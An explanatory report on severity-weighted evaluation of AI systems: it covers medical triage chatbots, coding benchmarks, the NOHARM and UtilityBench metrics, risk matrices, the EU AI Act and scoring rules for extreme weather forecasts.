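The team couldn't access ChatGPT Health, so the retest doesn't clear it. The retest also can't show whether the format changed the advice or only the scoring, because the models wrote a new answer each time. The symptom-only asthma vignette also produced mostly under-triage in every format, but the physician who checked a sample of the answers disagreed with the vignette's emergency label. If that physician is right, the main evidence for a positive correlation in the original study is a grading error. One physician's opinion can't settle this against three who cited clinical guidelines, but the disagreement shows how much the result depends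 on a single label.

These models performed worse in emergencies when information was missing. With the original prompt, they sent the asthma patient to the emergency department in all 12 runs with test results and in 4 of 12 without them. ChatGPT Health's tendency to become more cautious without test results may therefore not carry over to other systems.

### Triage systems that did better on emergencies

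Other triage studies have found the opposite pattern. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* tested a symptom checker on cases from Sweden's health inspectorate in which triage had gone wrong. The checker gave the right urgency in 96% of tests on cases that needed immediate care, compared with 75% on cases one level less urgent. On the mildest cases it was right in 61% of tests, and all its errors there overestimated the urgency. Difficulty therefore fell as severity rose, although the mildest level contained only three cases.

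In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, ChatGPT and Gemini each sent all five emergencies to the emergency department and overstated the urgency of a kidney infection. Five vignettes are too few to establish a low failure rate, but the main ChatGPT Health result is based on even fewer distinct emergencies.

*Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found under-triage rates between 2% and 17.2%. In one included study, a tool under-triaged 14 of 126 assessments, none of which involved life-threatening symptoms. No study in the review reported a serious adverse event attributable to AI triage. This is mildly reassuring, but studies of a few hundred patients could easily miss an event that happens once in several thousand.

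### Software bugs and their consequences

In programming, the best available evidence shows almost no correlation between difficulty and severity. It comes from *Not All Errors Are Equal* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which uses SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of 300 real problems from open-source software projects. For each problem, an AI system has to change the code so that a set of tests passes. The paper sorts the problems by how much damage a wrong fix could do if deployed. Low-consequence failures include a badly worded log message, medium ones include a crash that is easy to recover from, and high ones include corrupted data or a security hole.

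They defined a task's difficulty as one minus the average pass rate of 16 publicly tested systems, so the pattern could differ for a particular system. They then calculated Spearman correlations, which compare the ranking of tasks by difficulty with their ranking by consequence.

| Who or what rated the consequences | Tasks | Correlation with difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 300 | +0.047 |
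| Language model that saw the correct fix | 300 | −0.096 |
| Language model that saw only the problem report | 300 | −0.109 |
| Majority of three people | 75 | −0.066 |

None of the four correlations differs reliably from zero. With 300 tasks, sampling error could hide a correlation of up to about +0.16 on the keyword ratings, and less on the others. The human ratings are weaker evidence because a sample of 75 can reliably detect only correlations stronger than about 0.23.

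Errors in the ratings may have hidden part of a real correlation, because random errors pull a correlation towards zero. When He and colleagues had a second language model rate the same tasks, its ratings matched the first model's on only 48% of them. The second model put 55% of tasks in the highest class, compared with 15% for the first. The ratings do contain some information, though. Maintainers had copied 42% of the high-consequence fixes into older versions of their software, but only 8% of the low-consequence ones, which suggests that they also considered the high-consequence fixes more important.

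The difficulty measure also has a ceiling. Seventy-six of the tasks, a quarter of the benchmark, were solved by none of the 16 systems, so they all tie for the maximum difficulty. If the most dangerous tasks are also the hardest within that group, the correlation can't show it.

The choice of benchmark may matter more. SWE-bench Lite consists of small, self-contained fixes. Rebuilding a company's payment database is probably harder than any of them and could do far more damage if done wrong, but the set includes no task of that size. Leaving out such tasks can hide a correlation between difficulty and severity that exists across all programming work, a problem statisticians call *range restriction*. Similarly, height might hardly predict success among professional basketball players, although it helps a great deal in becoming one.

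Severity also depends on where the code runs. He and colleagues asked a language model to score the consequences of 100 of the tasks from 0 to 100. For the same tasks, the average score rose from 23 in a hobby project to 65 in a safety-critical industrial control system. If companies also give AI systems harder jobs in critical settings, difficulty and severity could be correlated across deployments even if they are unrelated within the benchmark.

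Multiplying the averages can also be unsafe when the correlation is near zero, because even a weak correlation can matter when severities vary widely. A rank correlation can miss this, because a security hole ranks only one step above a crash even though it might do a thousand times the damage.

A developer can also change the correlation by choosing which tasks go to its strongest systems. In a study by He and colleagues, the budget allowed the four strongest systems to handle a quarter of the tasks, while the four weakest handled the rest. When that quarter was chosen at random, the systems solved 19.4% of the high-consequence tasks and 18.0% of all tasks. When it consisted of the tasks that a language model had rated most consequential after reading only the problem reports, they solved 51.1% of the high-consequence tasks and 18.4% of all tasks. Overall accuracy barely changed, but the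 systems became much less likely to fail on high-consequence tasks than on the average task.

### Raising the stakes of the same decision

Cases with different stakes usually differ in many other ways too. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2026), in *CONTEXTADAPT*, tried to isolate the effect of stakes by changing them while keeping the right answer the same. They wrote scenarios about honesty, autonomy and confidentiality in medicine, law, finance and national security, and used published professional standards to determine the right answer. For example, a doctor has to tell a patient about an error whether its consequences are serious or minor. They ran 12 language models ten times on each scenario. Three of the 12 models then judged whether each recommended action matched the standard, without being told which model had written the response.

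On average, the models acted appropriately more often when the stakes were high (93.7% of the time) than when they were low (83.4%). The gap stayed between 9 and 11 points whichever single judge the researchers used.

The effect of higher stakes varied widely around the average. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi calculated it separately for each model, domain and value, which gave 144 comparisons. The median effect was close to zero, but the model did more than 20 points better when the stakes were high in 38 comparisons and more than 20 points worse in 5.

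In medicine, higher stakes greatly improved models' decisions in some cases and worsened them in others. When honesty required a doctor to disclose something, Llama 3.1 70B did so every time if the consequences were serious, but acted appropriately only 8.8% of the time if they were minor. When the right decision was to keep a patient's secret, 10 of the 12 models did worse at high stakes, with Gemma 3 27B falling from 92.5% to 30.0%.

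Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi suggest that both results occur because models are more willing to disclose information when a situation looks serious. This helps when disclosure is the right answer and hurts when it isn't. So the models may not be more careful when the stakes are high, and their better average may partly reflect how many scenarios called for disclosure. The scenarios are also hypothetical, and no practising professional checked the reference answers.

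For confidentiality, most of these models are not more reliable when the stakes are high, even though the 10-point average would lead a developer to expect that of a medical assistant. Testers therefore have to measure the sign of the correlation in each domain, and sometimes for each kind of decision within it.

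## Metrics that weight errors by severity

Breaking results down by severity shows where a system's failures fall, but people choosing between two systems usually want one number for each. A *severity-weighted metric* provides that number by counting each error in proportion to the harm the metric's designer assigns to it. The weighted error rate would equal the harm expected without safeguards if the weights matched the real harms and the test cases matched real use, but both conditions are hard to meet.

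The designer starts by defining levels of harm, such as mild, moderate and severe. Somebody then has to attach a level either to each test case or to each error. Labelling cases is cheaper, because a rater can do it once, before any system has answered. But a question can have many wrong answers. A dose that is slightly too low may do no damage, while one that is ten times too high may kill the patient, and a single label for the question treats them alike. The designer then chooses a weight for each level and a rule for combining the weighted errors. The simplest rule is

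weighted error rate = (*w*₁*n*₁ + *w*₂*n*₂ + *w*₃*n*₃) ÷ *N*

where *n* is the number of errors at each level, *w* is the weight of that level, and *N* is the number of test cases. If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary error rate.

### NOHARM: counting what medical advice leaves out

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) tested how much harm could result from following an AI system's medical advice. The researchers began with 100 questions that Stanford doctors had sent to specialists, and changed details so that patients couldn't be identified. They also made ten variants of each case, with differences that shouldn't affect the advice. Eight language models suggested good and bad ways to handle each case, and the researchers condensed these suggestions into 4,249 possible actions.

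Three physicians independently rated each action from 1 to 9. A 9 means that omitting the action could cause severe harm, and a 1 means that taking it could. Ratings of 8 and 2 indicate moderate harm, 7 and 3 indicate mild harm, and 4 to 6 are uncertain. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it as severe. Because the physicians rated the actions in advance, a language model only has to identify which actions a system's answer contains.

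The weights are 1 for mild, 8 for moderate and 24 for severe. The metric combines two scores:

precision = weight of appropriate actions recommended ÷ weight of all listed actions recommended

recall = weight of appropriate actions recommended ÷ weight of all appropriate actions

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Harmful recommendations lower precision, and omissions lower recall. Actions the answer only partly covers get half credit, and uncertain actions have a weight of one-third.

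Suppose a patient needs six things done. Omitting one could do severe harm (weight 24), omitting another could do moderate harm (weight 8), and omitting any of the other four could do mild harm (weight 1 each), so the total weight is 36. A system recommends all of them except the one whose omission could do severe harm, and it recommends nothing harmful. Its precision is 100%, but its recall is 12 out of 36, or 33%, so its F1 is 0.50. Without the weights, its recall would be five out of six, or 83%, and its F1 would be 0.91.

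Depending on the system, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained an error that could do severe harm. Four tools built for clinicians, which search medical sources before answering, had the lowest rates. Doing nothing could have done severe harm in 37% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, so a metric that counted only harmful recommendations would have missed most of them. However, the grader often counts an action as omitted if the answer implies it without stating it. The error rates also assume that a doctor would follow the answer as if it were complete, and Wu and colleagues warn against reading them as rates of harm in real clinics.

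Wu and colleagues chose the weights of 1, 8 and 24 by trying a grid of possible weights and taking the lowest ones in a region where small changes barely affected the ranking of the systems. That is a reasonable way to build a leaderboard, since the order then doesn't depend on the difference between 24 and, say, 30. But the weights aren't estimates of how much worse a severe error is than a mild one. If a severe error is a thousand times as bad as a mild one, the ranking could be wrong even though it is stable.

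These weights compare errors within a case, but the final score gives every case equal weight. A system can lose as much for omitting the only useful action in a mild case as for the same omission in a grave one. The weighted F1 can therefore miss what matters most here, which is whether a system does worse on graver cases. The severe-error rate, which Wu and colleagues report separately, is a better guide to that.

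### Keeping safety out of the overall average

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, proposed twelve measures of how dependable an AI agent is. Two of them concern safety, and they combine as

safety = 1 − P(violation) × E[severity given violation]

The first term is the share of tasks with at least one violation (a breach of a rule, such as charging a customer the wrong amount). A language model grades each violation as low (0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1), and the second term averages the worst grade from each task that had a violation. Like Srivastava and Sah's identity for expected loss, the metric already includes any correlation between violations and severity in the test.

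The team ran 15 models on 26 simulated customer-service tasks for an airline. Newer models broke the rules much less often, and high-severity violations were rare. The most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds.

An agent that commits a high-severity violation in one task out of 100 scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits a low-severity violation in four tasks out of 100. That score is close to perfect, even if the high-severity violation exposed thousands of customers' records.

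Rabanser and colleagues average an agent's consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall reliability score. They leave safety out because an agent that is safe 99% of the time and catastrophic the other 1% could otherwise offset its catastrophes by being more consistent. They recommend treating any deterioration in safety as a breach of a hard constraint. This prevents gains elsewhere from offsetting safety failures, but the safety score is itself an average over tasks. A count of high-severity violations, or the expected shortfall, would better capture the worst cases.

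### UtilityBench: when a model should decline to answer

A model can often avoid a harmful error by declining to answer, so a metric also needs a penalty for refusals. Otherwise, a system could get a perfect score by refusing everything. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies such a penalty in a test of 15,000 questions. Half of the questions have a verifiable answer. The other half lack necessary information or rest on a false premise, so the model should refuse or ask for clarification.

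A correct answer or a justified refusal earns 1 point. An unnecessary refusal loses *C* points, normally 2, and a wrong answer loses *L* points, where *L* varies by question. To set *L*, language models compared four questions at a time and selected the one where a wrong answer would do the most harm and the one where it would do the least. A statistical model converted these choices into penalties from 0.07 to 105, with the median fixed at 2.

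These prices determine how confident a model should be before it answers. If its chance of being right is *p*, answering an answerable question earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* points on average, and refusing earns −*C*. Answering is therefore the better choice when

*p* ≥ (*L* − *C*) ÷ (1 + *L*)

At the normal penalty for refusing, a model should always answer a question if the penalty for a wrong answer is 2. If that penalty is 15, about what the judges assigned to a question on treating hand tremors, the model should answer only if it is at least 81% sure. At a penalty of 105, it should be at least 97% sure.

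The final score, UtilityAUC, also depends on which responses a model is most confident about. The calculation starts with a refusal to every question, then replaces the refusals with the model's actual responses, from most to least confident. It averages the points over this process and rescales the result so that 0 is the worst possible score and 1 is the best. A severe mistake lowers the score more if the model was confident about it. In the main comparison of 20 models, however, Lei and colleagues could measure confidence only by whether a model had answered or refused.

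| Model | Correct on answerable questions | Refused when it should | UtilityAUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.0% | 62.4% | 0.730 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 61.7% | 91.9% | 0.823 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 60.6% | 90.4% | 0.820 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 60.5% | 82.1% | 0.748 |

GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest accuracy of the 20 models on answerable questions, but Gemini 3.6 Flash had the highest UtilityAUC. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted more questions, which helped it when the penalty for mistakes was small and hurt it when the penalty was large.

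When Lei and colleagues varied the penalty for refusing from 0 to 64, the ranking hardly changed between 0.5 and 4, but it shifted noticeably at 8 and substantially from 16 upwards. Higher penalties favoured GPT-5.6 Sol. The better choice therefore depends partly on how easily a user who gets no answer can find help elsewhere, and also on the mix of questions. Cautious models benefit here because half of the questions call for a refusal, which is probably a far larger share than most chatbots receive.

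### Priorities that nobody chose

A metric with one fixed weight can also conflate a model's ability with its priorities. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*. Using the emergency vignettes on which Ramaswamy and colleagues had tested ChatGPT Health, they asked each model how likely the patient was to need emergency care and, in a separate query, what the patient should do.

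Suppose that missing an emergency is *r* times as bad as sending someone to the emergency department unnecessarily. The expected harm is lowest if the model refers every patient whose chance of needing emergency care is above 1 ÷ (1 + *r*). This threshold is 50% if *r* is 1 and about 9% if *r* is 10. Yamin and colleagues could estimate a model's threshold by comparing its probabilities with its recommendations, then calculate the *r* that its behaviour implied.

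The four models in the main comparison distinguished emergencies from non-emergencies well. A randomly chosen emergency received a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-emergency 95% to 99% of the time. But the models' recommendations differed considerably. ChatGPT Health had caught 48% of emergencies and sent about 10% of other patients to the emergency department. Other models caught 94% to 100%, with false-alarm rates of 12% to 28%. The implied *r* varied widely across 18 combinations of model and reasoning setting, although nobody had told the models how to weigh the two errors. The comparison with the physicians' labels has the same weakness as the original study, which tested only a few distinct emergencies.

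The team then stated a value of *r* in the prompt, telling GPT-5-mini, which ChatGPT Health reportedly used, that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral. The share of emergencies the model handled correctly rose by about half. Unnecessary referrals didn't increase, although lowering the threshold alone usually produces more of them. Yamin and colleagues suggest that the deployed service may not have applied any single trade-off consistently, but they couldn't test this because that version was no longer available.

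A low score on a fixed-weight metric could therefore mean that a model can't recognize emergencies, or that its default priorities differ from the tester's. The first problem needs a better model, but stating the tester's priorities in the prompt might fix the second. This doesn't always work. The smallest models barely responded to stated priorities when run without reasoning, and Claude models shifted in the right direction but less than instructed.

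### How a new weight reverses a ranking

Two hypothetical triage models sit at opposite ends of the range that Yamin and colleagues found. The selective model catches 94% of emergencies and unnecessarily refers 12% of other patients, while the cautious model catches every emergency but unnecessarily refers 28% of other patients. On a test with 64 emergencies and 512 other cases, the selective model would miss about 4 emergencies and make about 61 unnecessary referrals, while the cautious model would miss none and make about 143.

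If a missed emergency counts as 10 unnecessary referrals, the selective model has a weighted error total of about 100, which is better than the cautious model's 143. If a missed emergency counts as 50, the selective model's total rises to about 253, which is worse than the cautious model's. The ranking changes at a weight of about 21.

That break-even point also depends on how common emergencies are, and they make up 11% of this test. If they make up 2% of real cases, the selective model will miss 12 emergencies in every 10,000 cases but avoid 1,568 unnecessary referrals, so the break-even weight is about 131. With a weight of 50, the cautious model would score better on the test even though the selective model would do less harm in use.

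Some comparisons depend much less on the weight. On the same 576 cases, the selective model beats ChatGPT Health unless a missed emergency is less than about a third as bad as an unnecessary referral, which few doctors, if any, would believe.

### Treating levels as amounts

Labels such as mild, moderate and severe form an *ordinal* scale, which ranks harms without specifying how far apart they are. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, points out that addition and multiplication have no defined meaning on such a scale. Replacing the labels with numbers makes the arithmetic possible, but someone still has to justify the distances between the numbers.

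The choice of weights can hide a large difference between systems. The table applies four sets of weights to the same failures by the two hypothetical systems compared earlier, an uneven one that fails most often in crises and a steady one that fails equally often in every condition.

| Weights for routine, demanding and crisis failures | Uneven system, weighted errors per 100 cases | Steady system, weighted errors per 100 cases | Uneven ÷ steady |
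|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 : 1 | 1.65 | 2.50 | 0.66 |
| 1 : 2 : 4 | 3.00 | 2.80 | 1.07 |
| 1 : 8 : 24 | 11.70 | 4.65 | 2.5 |
| 1 : 10 : 1,000 | 305.40 | 29.50 | 10.4 |

The second row has the same proportions as the agent reliability metric's weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. If crises are a thousand times as bad as routine failures, those weights make a tenfold difference in harm look like a 7% difference. The NOHARM weights show a clear difference but understate it by a factor of about four.

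A narrow range of severity weights can be reasonable. The harms an airline's customer-service agent can cause may vary less in severity than those a medical chatbot can cause, and Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as subjective design choices. But a designer who used the same weights for an agent that could shut down a hospital's computers would be assuming that its harms also vary little in severity.

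UtilityBench avoids fixed levels, and its costs span a factor of about 1,500. However, the ratio between two costs reflects how consistently the judges considered one error worse than the other, not necessarily how much worse it is. Almost everyone would agree that losing $110 is worse than losing $100, and such strong agreement can produce a large ratio even though the losses are nearly equal. Lei and colleagues say their ratios are broadly consistent with research on how people perceive magnitudes, but they don't check the costs against actual harm.

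Another approach uses only the order of the severity levels, without giving each level a numerical weight. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) ranks types of AI harm this way, by how reported incidents are concentrated across the levels. This avoids false precision and can help a regulator set priorities, but it can't show whether one severe incident outweighs a hundred mild ones, which someone choosing between the two systems in the table needs to know.

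### Who grades the severity

Language models often grade the errors because tests contain far more of them than experts have time to read. To check their model judges, Lei and colleagues asked 25 graduate students to compare the consequences of errors on 1,500 of the questions. The rank correlation between the students' and the models' judgements was 0.71, and it increased as the researchers combined more judgements from either group. The correlation wasn't just due to both groups considering some subjects more serious than others, such as medicine compared with trivia.

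A correlation of 0.71 is good evidence that models and people broadly agree on which errors are worse. But it counts the order of two trivial errors as much as the order of two disastrous ones. In a weighted score, a few questions with severity weights near 100 can count for more than dozens of ordinary ones, so agreement about the most severe errors matters most.

Models can also be biased in how severely they judge particular types of error. In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 25 university students rate image descriptions that each contained one mistake. On a scale from 0 to 100, the students rated descriptions with a wrong colour about 16 points lower than those with a wrong age. GPT-4o rated the two about equally. The experiment measured caption quality rather than harm, and the models are now old. But it illustrates a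 problem that repeated grading can't solve, because the same model will usually repeat the same bias.

Human raters disagree too. Vei and colleagues note that curators of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, often give the same incident different severity ratings. In NOHARM, the three physicians' ratings of appropriate and inappropriate actions were within two points of each other 95.5% of the time, but Wu and colleagues consider judgements of severe harm "inherently noisy". They count an error as severe only if all three physicians call it severe, which prevents one physician from tripling an error's weight. But an error counts as moderate if two physicians call it severe and one doesn't, so the rule probably underestimates some severe errors.

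NOHARM sensibly has physicians decide how severe each error would be and uses a language model only to identify which errors a system made. On 1,410 labels, the model agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other, with kappas of 0.80 and 0.78 respectively (kappa measures agreement beyond chance). In a study by He and colleagues, the two models that graded the consequences of programming tasks disagreed about half the time. The studies are too different to compare directly, but recognizing a listed error is plausibly easier than judging how much harm it would do.

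### Why risk matrices can be worse than guessing

Many organizations use a risk matrix instead of calculating a weighted score. The matrix rates each hazard by the cell where its likelihood level and severity level meet. This discards information about both likelihood and severity.

Krisper gives an example using a US military standard. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Both leaks arguably belong in the highest frequency class. The small leak has negligible severity, so it gets a medium rating, while the large leak gets a high rating. But the small leak adds up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the large one.

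The risk analyst Anthony Cox proved that risk matrices, which rate hazards by likelihood and severity, can do worse than random guessing when the two are negatively correlated. They can also rank hazards in the wrong order. Suppose that likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, and a matrix divides each at 0.5. It rates a hazard low if both values are below 0.5, high if both are above, and medium otherwise. If each hazard's likelihood and severity add up to 0.75, so that more likely hazards are always milder, then every hazard rated medium has a lower expected harm (likelihood times severity) than every hazard rated low.

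The matrix gives a medium rating to a hazard with a likelihood of 0.65 and a severity of 0.10, and a low rating to one with a likelihood of 0.35 and a severity of 0.40. But the first has an expected harm of 0.065, and the second has an expected harm of 0.14. The same reversal occurs among all hazards whose likelihood and severity add up to 0.75, because those rated medium have an expected harm below 0.125 and those rated low have one above it. Whenever the matrix ranks one of these hazards above another, it gets the order wrong, whereas random guessing would be right half the time.

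Cox, as quoted by the publisher Wolters Kluwer, says that risk matrices can be very useful when likelihood and severity are positively correlated, but that negative correlation may be common in practice. Matrices are therefore least reliable when the correlation is negative, while plain averages underestimate harm when it is positive. A severity-weighted metric is safer than a matrix in one respect, because it uses the measured failure rate instead of a likelihood level, but it can still be inaccurate if its severity levels are too coarse.

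### Two ways to read the AI Act

The EU AI Act defines risk as a "combination" of probability and severity but doesn't specify how to combine them. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) compares several readings. Under the expected-risk reading, a regulator multiplies the probability of each harm by its severity and adds up the results. Under the severity-first reading, the regulator first decides which harms are severe enough to matter, then considers how likely they are.

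These readings can rank rare disasters differently. A one-in-a-million chance of a harm with a severity of a million has the same expected risk as a certain harm with a severity of 1, so the two rank equally under the expected-risk reading. Under the severity-first reading, the rare disaster can fall in a higher class.

Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act implies an approach that puts severity first but also weighs a system's purpose and the costs of regulation. With some exceptions, the Act bans police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places, regardless of how likely it is to cause harm. It also lists high-risk uses by how serious their effects could be, then lets a provider argue that a particular system poses no significant risk. Their interpretation is plausible, but the European Commission hasn't issued a specific method for calculating risk.

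Regulators who follow the severity-first reading can miss harms that add up, such as the small leak in Krisper's example, if they set aside every mild harm before looking at frequency. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of social media posts that each affect a user's mental health only slightly.

Both readings also allow "risk hacking", in which a provider picks the definitions that make its system look safest. A provider could report that one interaction in a million causes harm, even though at that rate a system used ten million times a year will almost certainly harm someone that year. It could also collect very little data and report that it has observed no harm.

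For a test report, the expected-risk reading supports a weighted error rate. The severity-first reading supports a separate limit on severe failures, such as Rabanser and colleagues' hard constraint, that good results elsewhere can't offset. There is little reason to choose between them, since the same data can be used for both.

### What to publish with a weighted score

The most useful figures a tester can publish are the number of failures at each severity level and the number of cases where such a failure was possible. Readers can then apply their own weights and see whether a rate of zero comes from five cases or five thousand. The counts should include harmful omissions and unnecessary refusals. The tester should also explain who or what assigned the levels, how often the raters agreed, and where the tester's weights came from, including whether they were chosen to keep a ranking stable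 rather than to estimate harm.

The tester should then repeat the comparison with other plausible weights and report the weights at which the ranking changes. Yamin and colleagues recommend testing models under a range of priorities for a similar reason. If the system follows instructions about priorities, the tester should state the weights in the prompt so that the score doesn't depend on default priorities that nobody chose.

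If one system has fewer failures in total, fewer that are at least moderate, and fewer that are severe, it has the lower weighted error rate under any weights that rise with severity, so evaluators can compare the two without choosing weights. For the two systems in the table above, the choice depends on the weights, because the uneven system has fewer failures in total but more in demanding cases and crises. If a demanding failure counts twice as much as a routine one, the steady system is the better choice whenever a crisis failure counts more than about 3.3 times as much as a routine one.

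## Scoring a system on extreme cases: the dispute over AI weather forecasts

Testers who care mostly about severe failures could avoid choosing weights by testing a system only on severe cases. This works badly if they pick the cases by how they turned out, because a system that always predicts disaster will then get a perfect score.

Suppose two forecasters decide each day for 1,000 days whether to issue a heat warning, and dangerous heat occurs on 20 of those days.

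| | Careful forecaster | Alarmist |
|---|---|---|
| Hits (warning, and the heat came) | 15 | 20 |
| Misses (no warning, but the heat came) | 5 | 0 |
| False alarms (warning, but no heat came) | 10 | 980 |
| Correct all-clears | 970 | 0 |

On the 20 dangerous days, the alarmist is always right and the careful forecaster is right only 75% of the time. But the alarmist warns every day, so people learn nothing from the warnings. When false alarms are counted too, the alarmist does better only if a miss is more than 194 times as bad as a false alarm.

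Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) named the problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma*. If the public judges forecasters only after disasters, honest forecasters will look worse than those who exaggerate. Similarly, a health chatbot that sent everyone to the emergency department would score 100% on emergencies, and its over-triage would show up only in milder cases.

Even a very good forecast looks biased when someone checks it only on extreme outcomes. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday and asks whether anyone had predicted the demand. If the shop checks its forecasts only on days like that, they will seem too low, even if they are right on average.

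Lerch and colleagues demonstrated this with 10,000 simulated outcomes on a scale where the average is 0 and about 5% of outcomes exceed 1.64. Each outcome had a predictable part and a larger, random part. The best possible single-number forecast is the predictable part. But when the outcome is 2, that forecast is on average only 0.67, because outcomes that high are usually partly due to chance. A forecaster who always adds 2.5 to it would predict 3.17 on average, which is slightly closer to 2. But when outcomes are easy to predict, the forecast without the added 2.5 is closer even on the extreme cases.

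### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a forecast once the outcome is known. It is *proper* if forecasters can't lower their expected penalty by reporting something they don't believe. If *G* is the forecaster's real belief about an outcome *Y*, *F* is any other forecast, and *S* is the penalty, then

E[*S*(*G*, *Y*)] ≤ E[*S*(*F*, *Y*)]

where both averages are over outcomes that follow *G*.

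The Brier score is a proper score for yes-or-no events. Its penalty is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the chance of dangerous heat is 30% expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying so and 0.70 for saying 100%. But if the tester scores only the days when the heat came, the penalty is 0.49 for the honest forecast and 0 for the 100% forecast. The same problem arises whenever a tester multiplies a proper score by a weight that varies with the outcome. The forecaster's best strategy is then to scale the probability of each outcome in proportion to its weight.

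For a quantity such as temperature, forecasters often use the *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS:

CRPS(*F*, *y*) = ∫ (*F*(*z*) − **1**{*y* ≤ *z*})² d*z*

Here *F*(*z*) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be at most *z*, and **1**{*y* ≤ *z*} is 1 if the actual temperature *y* was at most *z* and 0 otherwise. The formula applies the Brier score at every possible temperature and adds up the results. For a single-number forecast, the total equals the absolute error.

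The threshold-weighted version adds a weight inside the integral:

twCRPS(*F*, *y*) = ∫ *w*(*z*) (*F*(*z*) − **1**{*y* ≤ *z*})² d*z*

To focus on temperatures above 40 °C, the tester sets *w*(*z*) to 1 from 40 °C upwards and 0 below. The weight depends on *z*, a position on the temperature scale, and not on the temperature that occurred, so every day stays in the test, including the mild ones. On each day, the tester checks only the probabilities the forecaster gave for exceeding 40 °C and each higher temperature.

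Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, illustrate this with a forecast centred on 41 °C, with a standard deviation of 1 °C, for a place where the record is 40 °C. The formula gives a penalty of 1.45 if the temperature reaches 43 °C and 0.60 if it stays at or below 40 °C. Exaggerating by centring the forecast on 43 °C would cut the first penalty to 0.23 but raise the second to 2.44. If 43 °C and 38 °C were the only possible outcomes, this would lower the expected penalty only if 43 °C had at least a 60% chance, and a forecast centred there would then hardly be an exaggeration.

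In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the threshold-weighted score restores the correct order (lower is better):

| Forecast | CRPS, all outcomes | CRPS, only outcomes above 1.64 | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Same forecast every time | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Best possible plus 2.5 | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The weighted score barely separates the first two forecasts. Weighting doesn't add data about rare outcomes, and in most of their simulations, Lerch and colleagues found that weighted scores were no better than ordinary ones at detecting the better forecast. A weighted score also leaves out everything below the threshold, so testers should report an ordinary score too.

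### The case for physics-based forecasts

Traditional weather models solve equations for how the atmosphere moves, while AI models learn patterns from past weather. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (April 2026), Zhang, Fischer and colleagues compared three AI models with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The AI models were GraphCast from Google DeepMind, Pangu-Weather from Huawei, and FuXi from a team in Shanghai. All four models are *deterministic*, which means they give one value for each place and time.

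The team counted a record whenever the temperature or wind speed in a grid cell passed the most extreme value for that cell and calendar month in 1979–2017. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Each record is for one grid cell at one time, so a single heatwave can produce many records.

Nobody has a perfect record of the weather everywhere, so evaluators score forecasts against an estimate called the *reference truth*. For the AI models, Zhang and colleagues used ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the models had trained on. For HRES, they used ECMWF's operational analysis, the estimate of current weather that HRES starts from.

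Their main metric was the root mean square error, a measure of typical error that gives large errors extra weight. Over all land forecasts for 2020, GraphCast and FuXi beat HRES on temperature at most lead times (how far ahead the forecast looks), and all three AI models beat it on wind at nearly all lead times. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme weather in the training data. The results for 2018 were similar.

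If this is right, AI weather models lose their advantage where forecasts matter most. Sebastian Engelke, one of the researchers, concluded in a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology press release (KIT, 2026) that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events.

Zhang and colleagues knew about the forecaster's dilemma and made several checks. They compared hits with false alarms at a range of warning thresholds, and HRES did better than GraphCast for every type of record. HRES was also more accurate than an operational version of GraphCast on cases where both had forecast a record, a comparison that avoids selecting by outcome. Finally, HRES did better than the operational AI models when they scored all of them against the same ground truth, ECMWF's analysis.

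### The same models under different scores

*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, June 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the same three AI models in the same year. The researchers judged every model against ERA5 and defined monthly records relative to 1979–2019. They converted each single-value forecast into probabilities, based on what had happened when that model gave lower or higher values, and scored these with the threshold-weighted CRPS. GraphCast beat HRES on every type of temperature, wind, air pressure and rain record at every lead time they tested.

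The conversion corrects a model's systematic errors before scoring it. A thermometer that always reads three degrees low still shows which days are hottest. The June study therefore measured how much information the forecasts contained, while Zhang and colleagues measured how accurate they were without correction. The June study reports *potential* skill because it fitted the conversion to the same data it scored. When it fitted the conversion to earlier years instead, the order of Pangu-Weather and HRES largely held for the hottest and coldest 1% of past values, but scores generally fell further below potential skill at more extreme thresholds.

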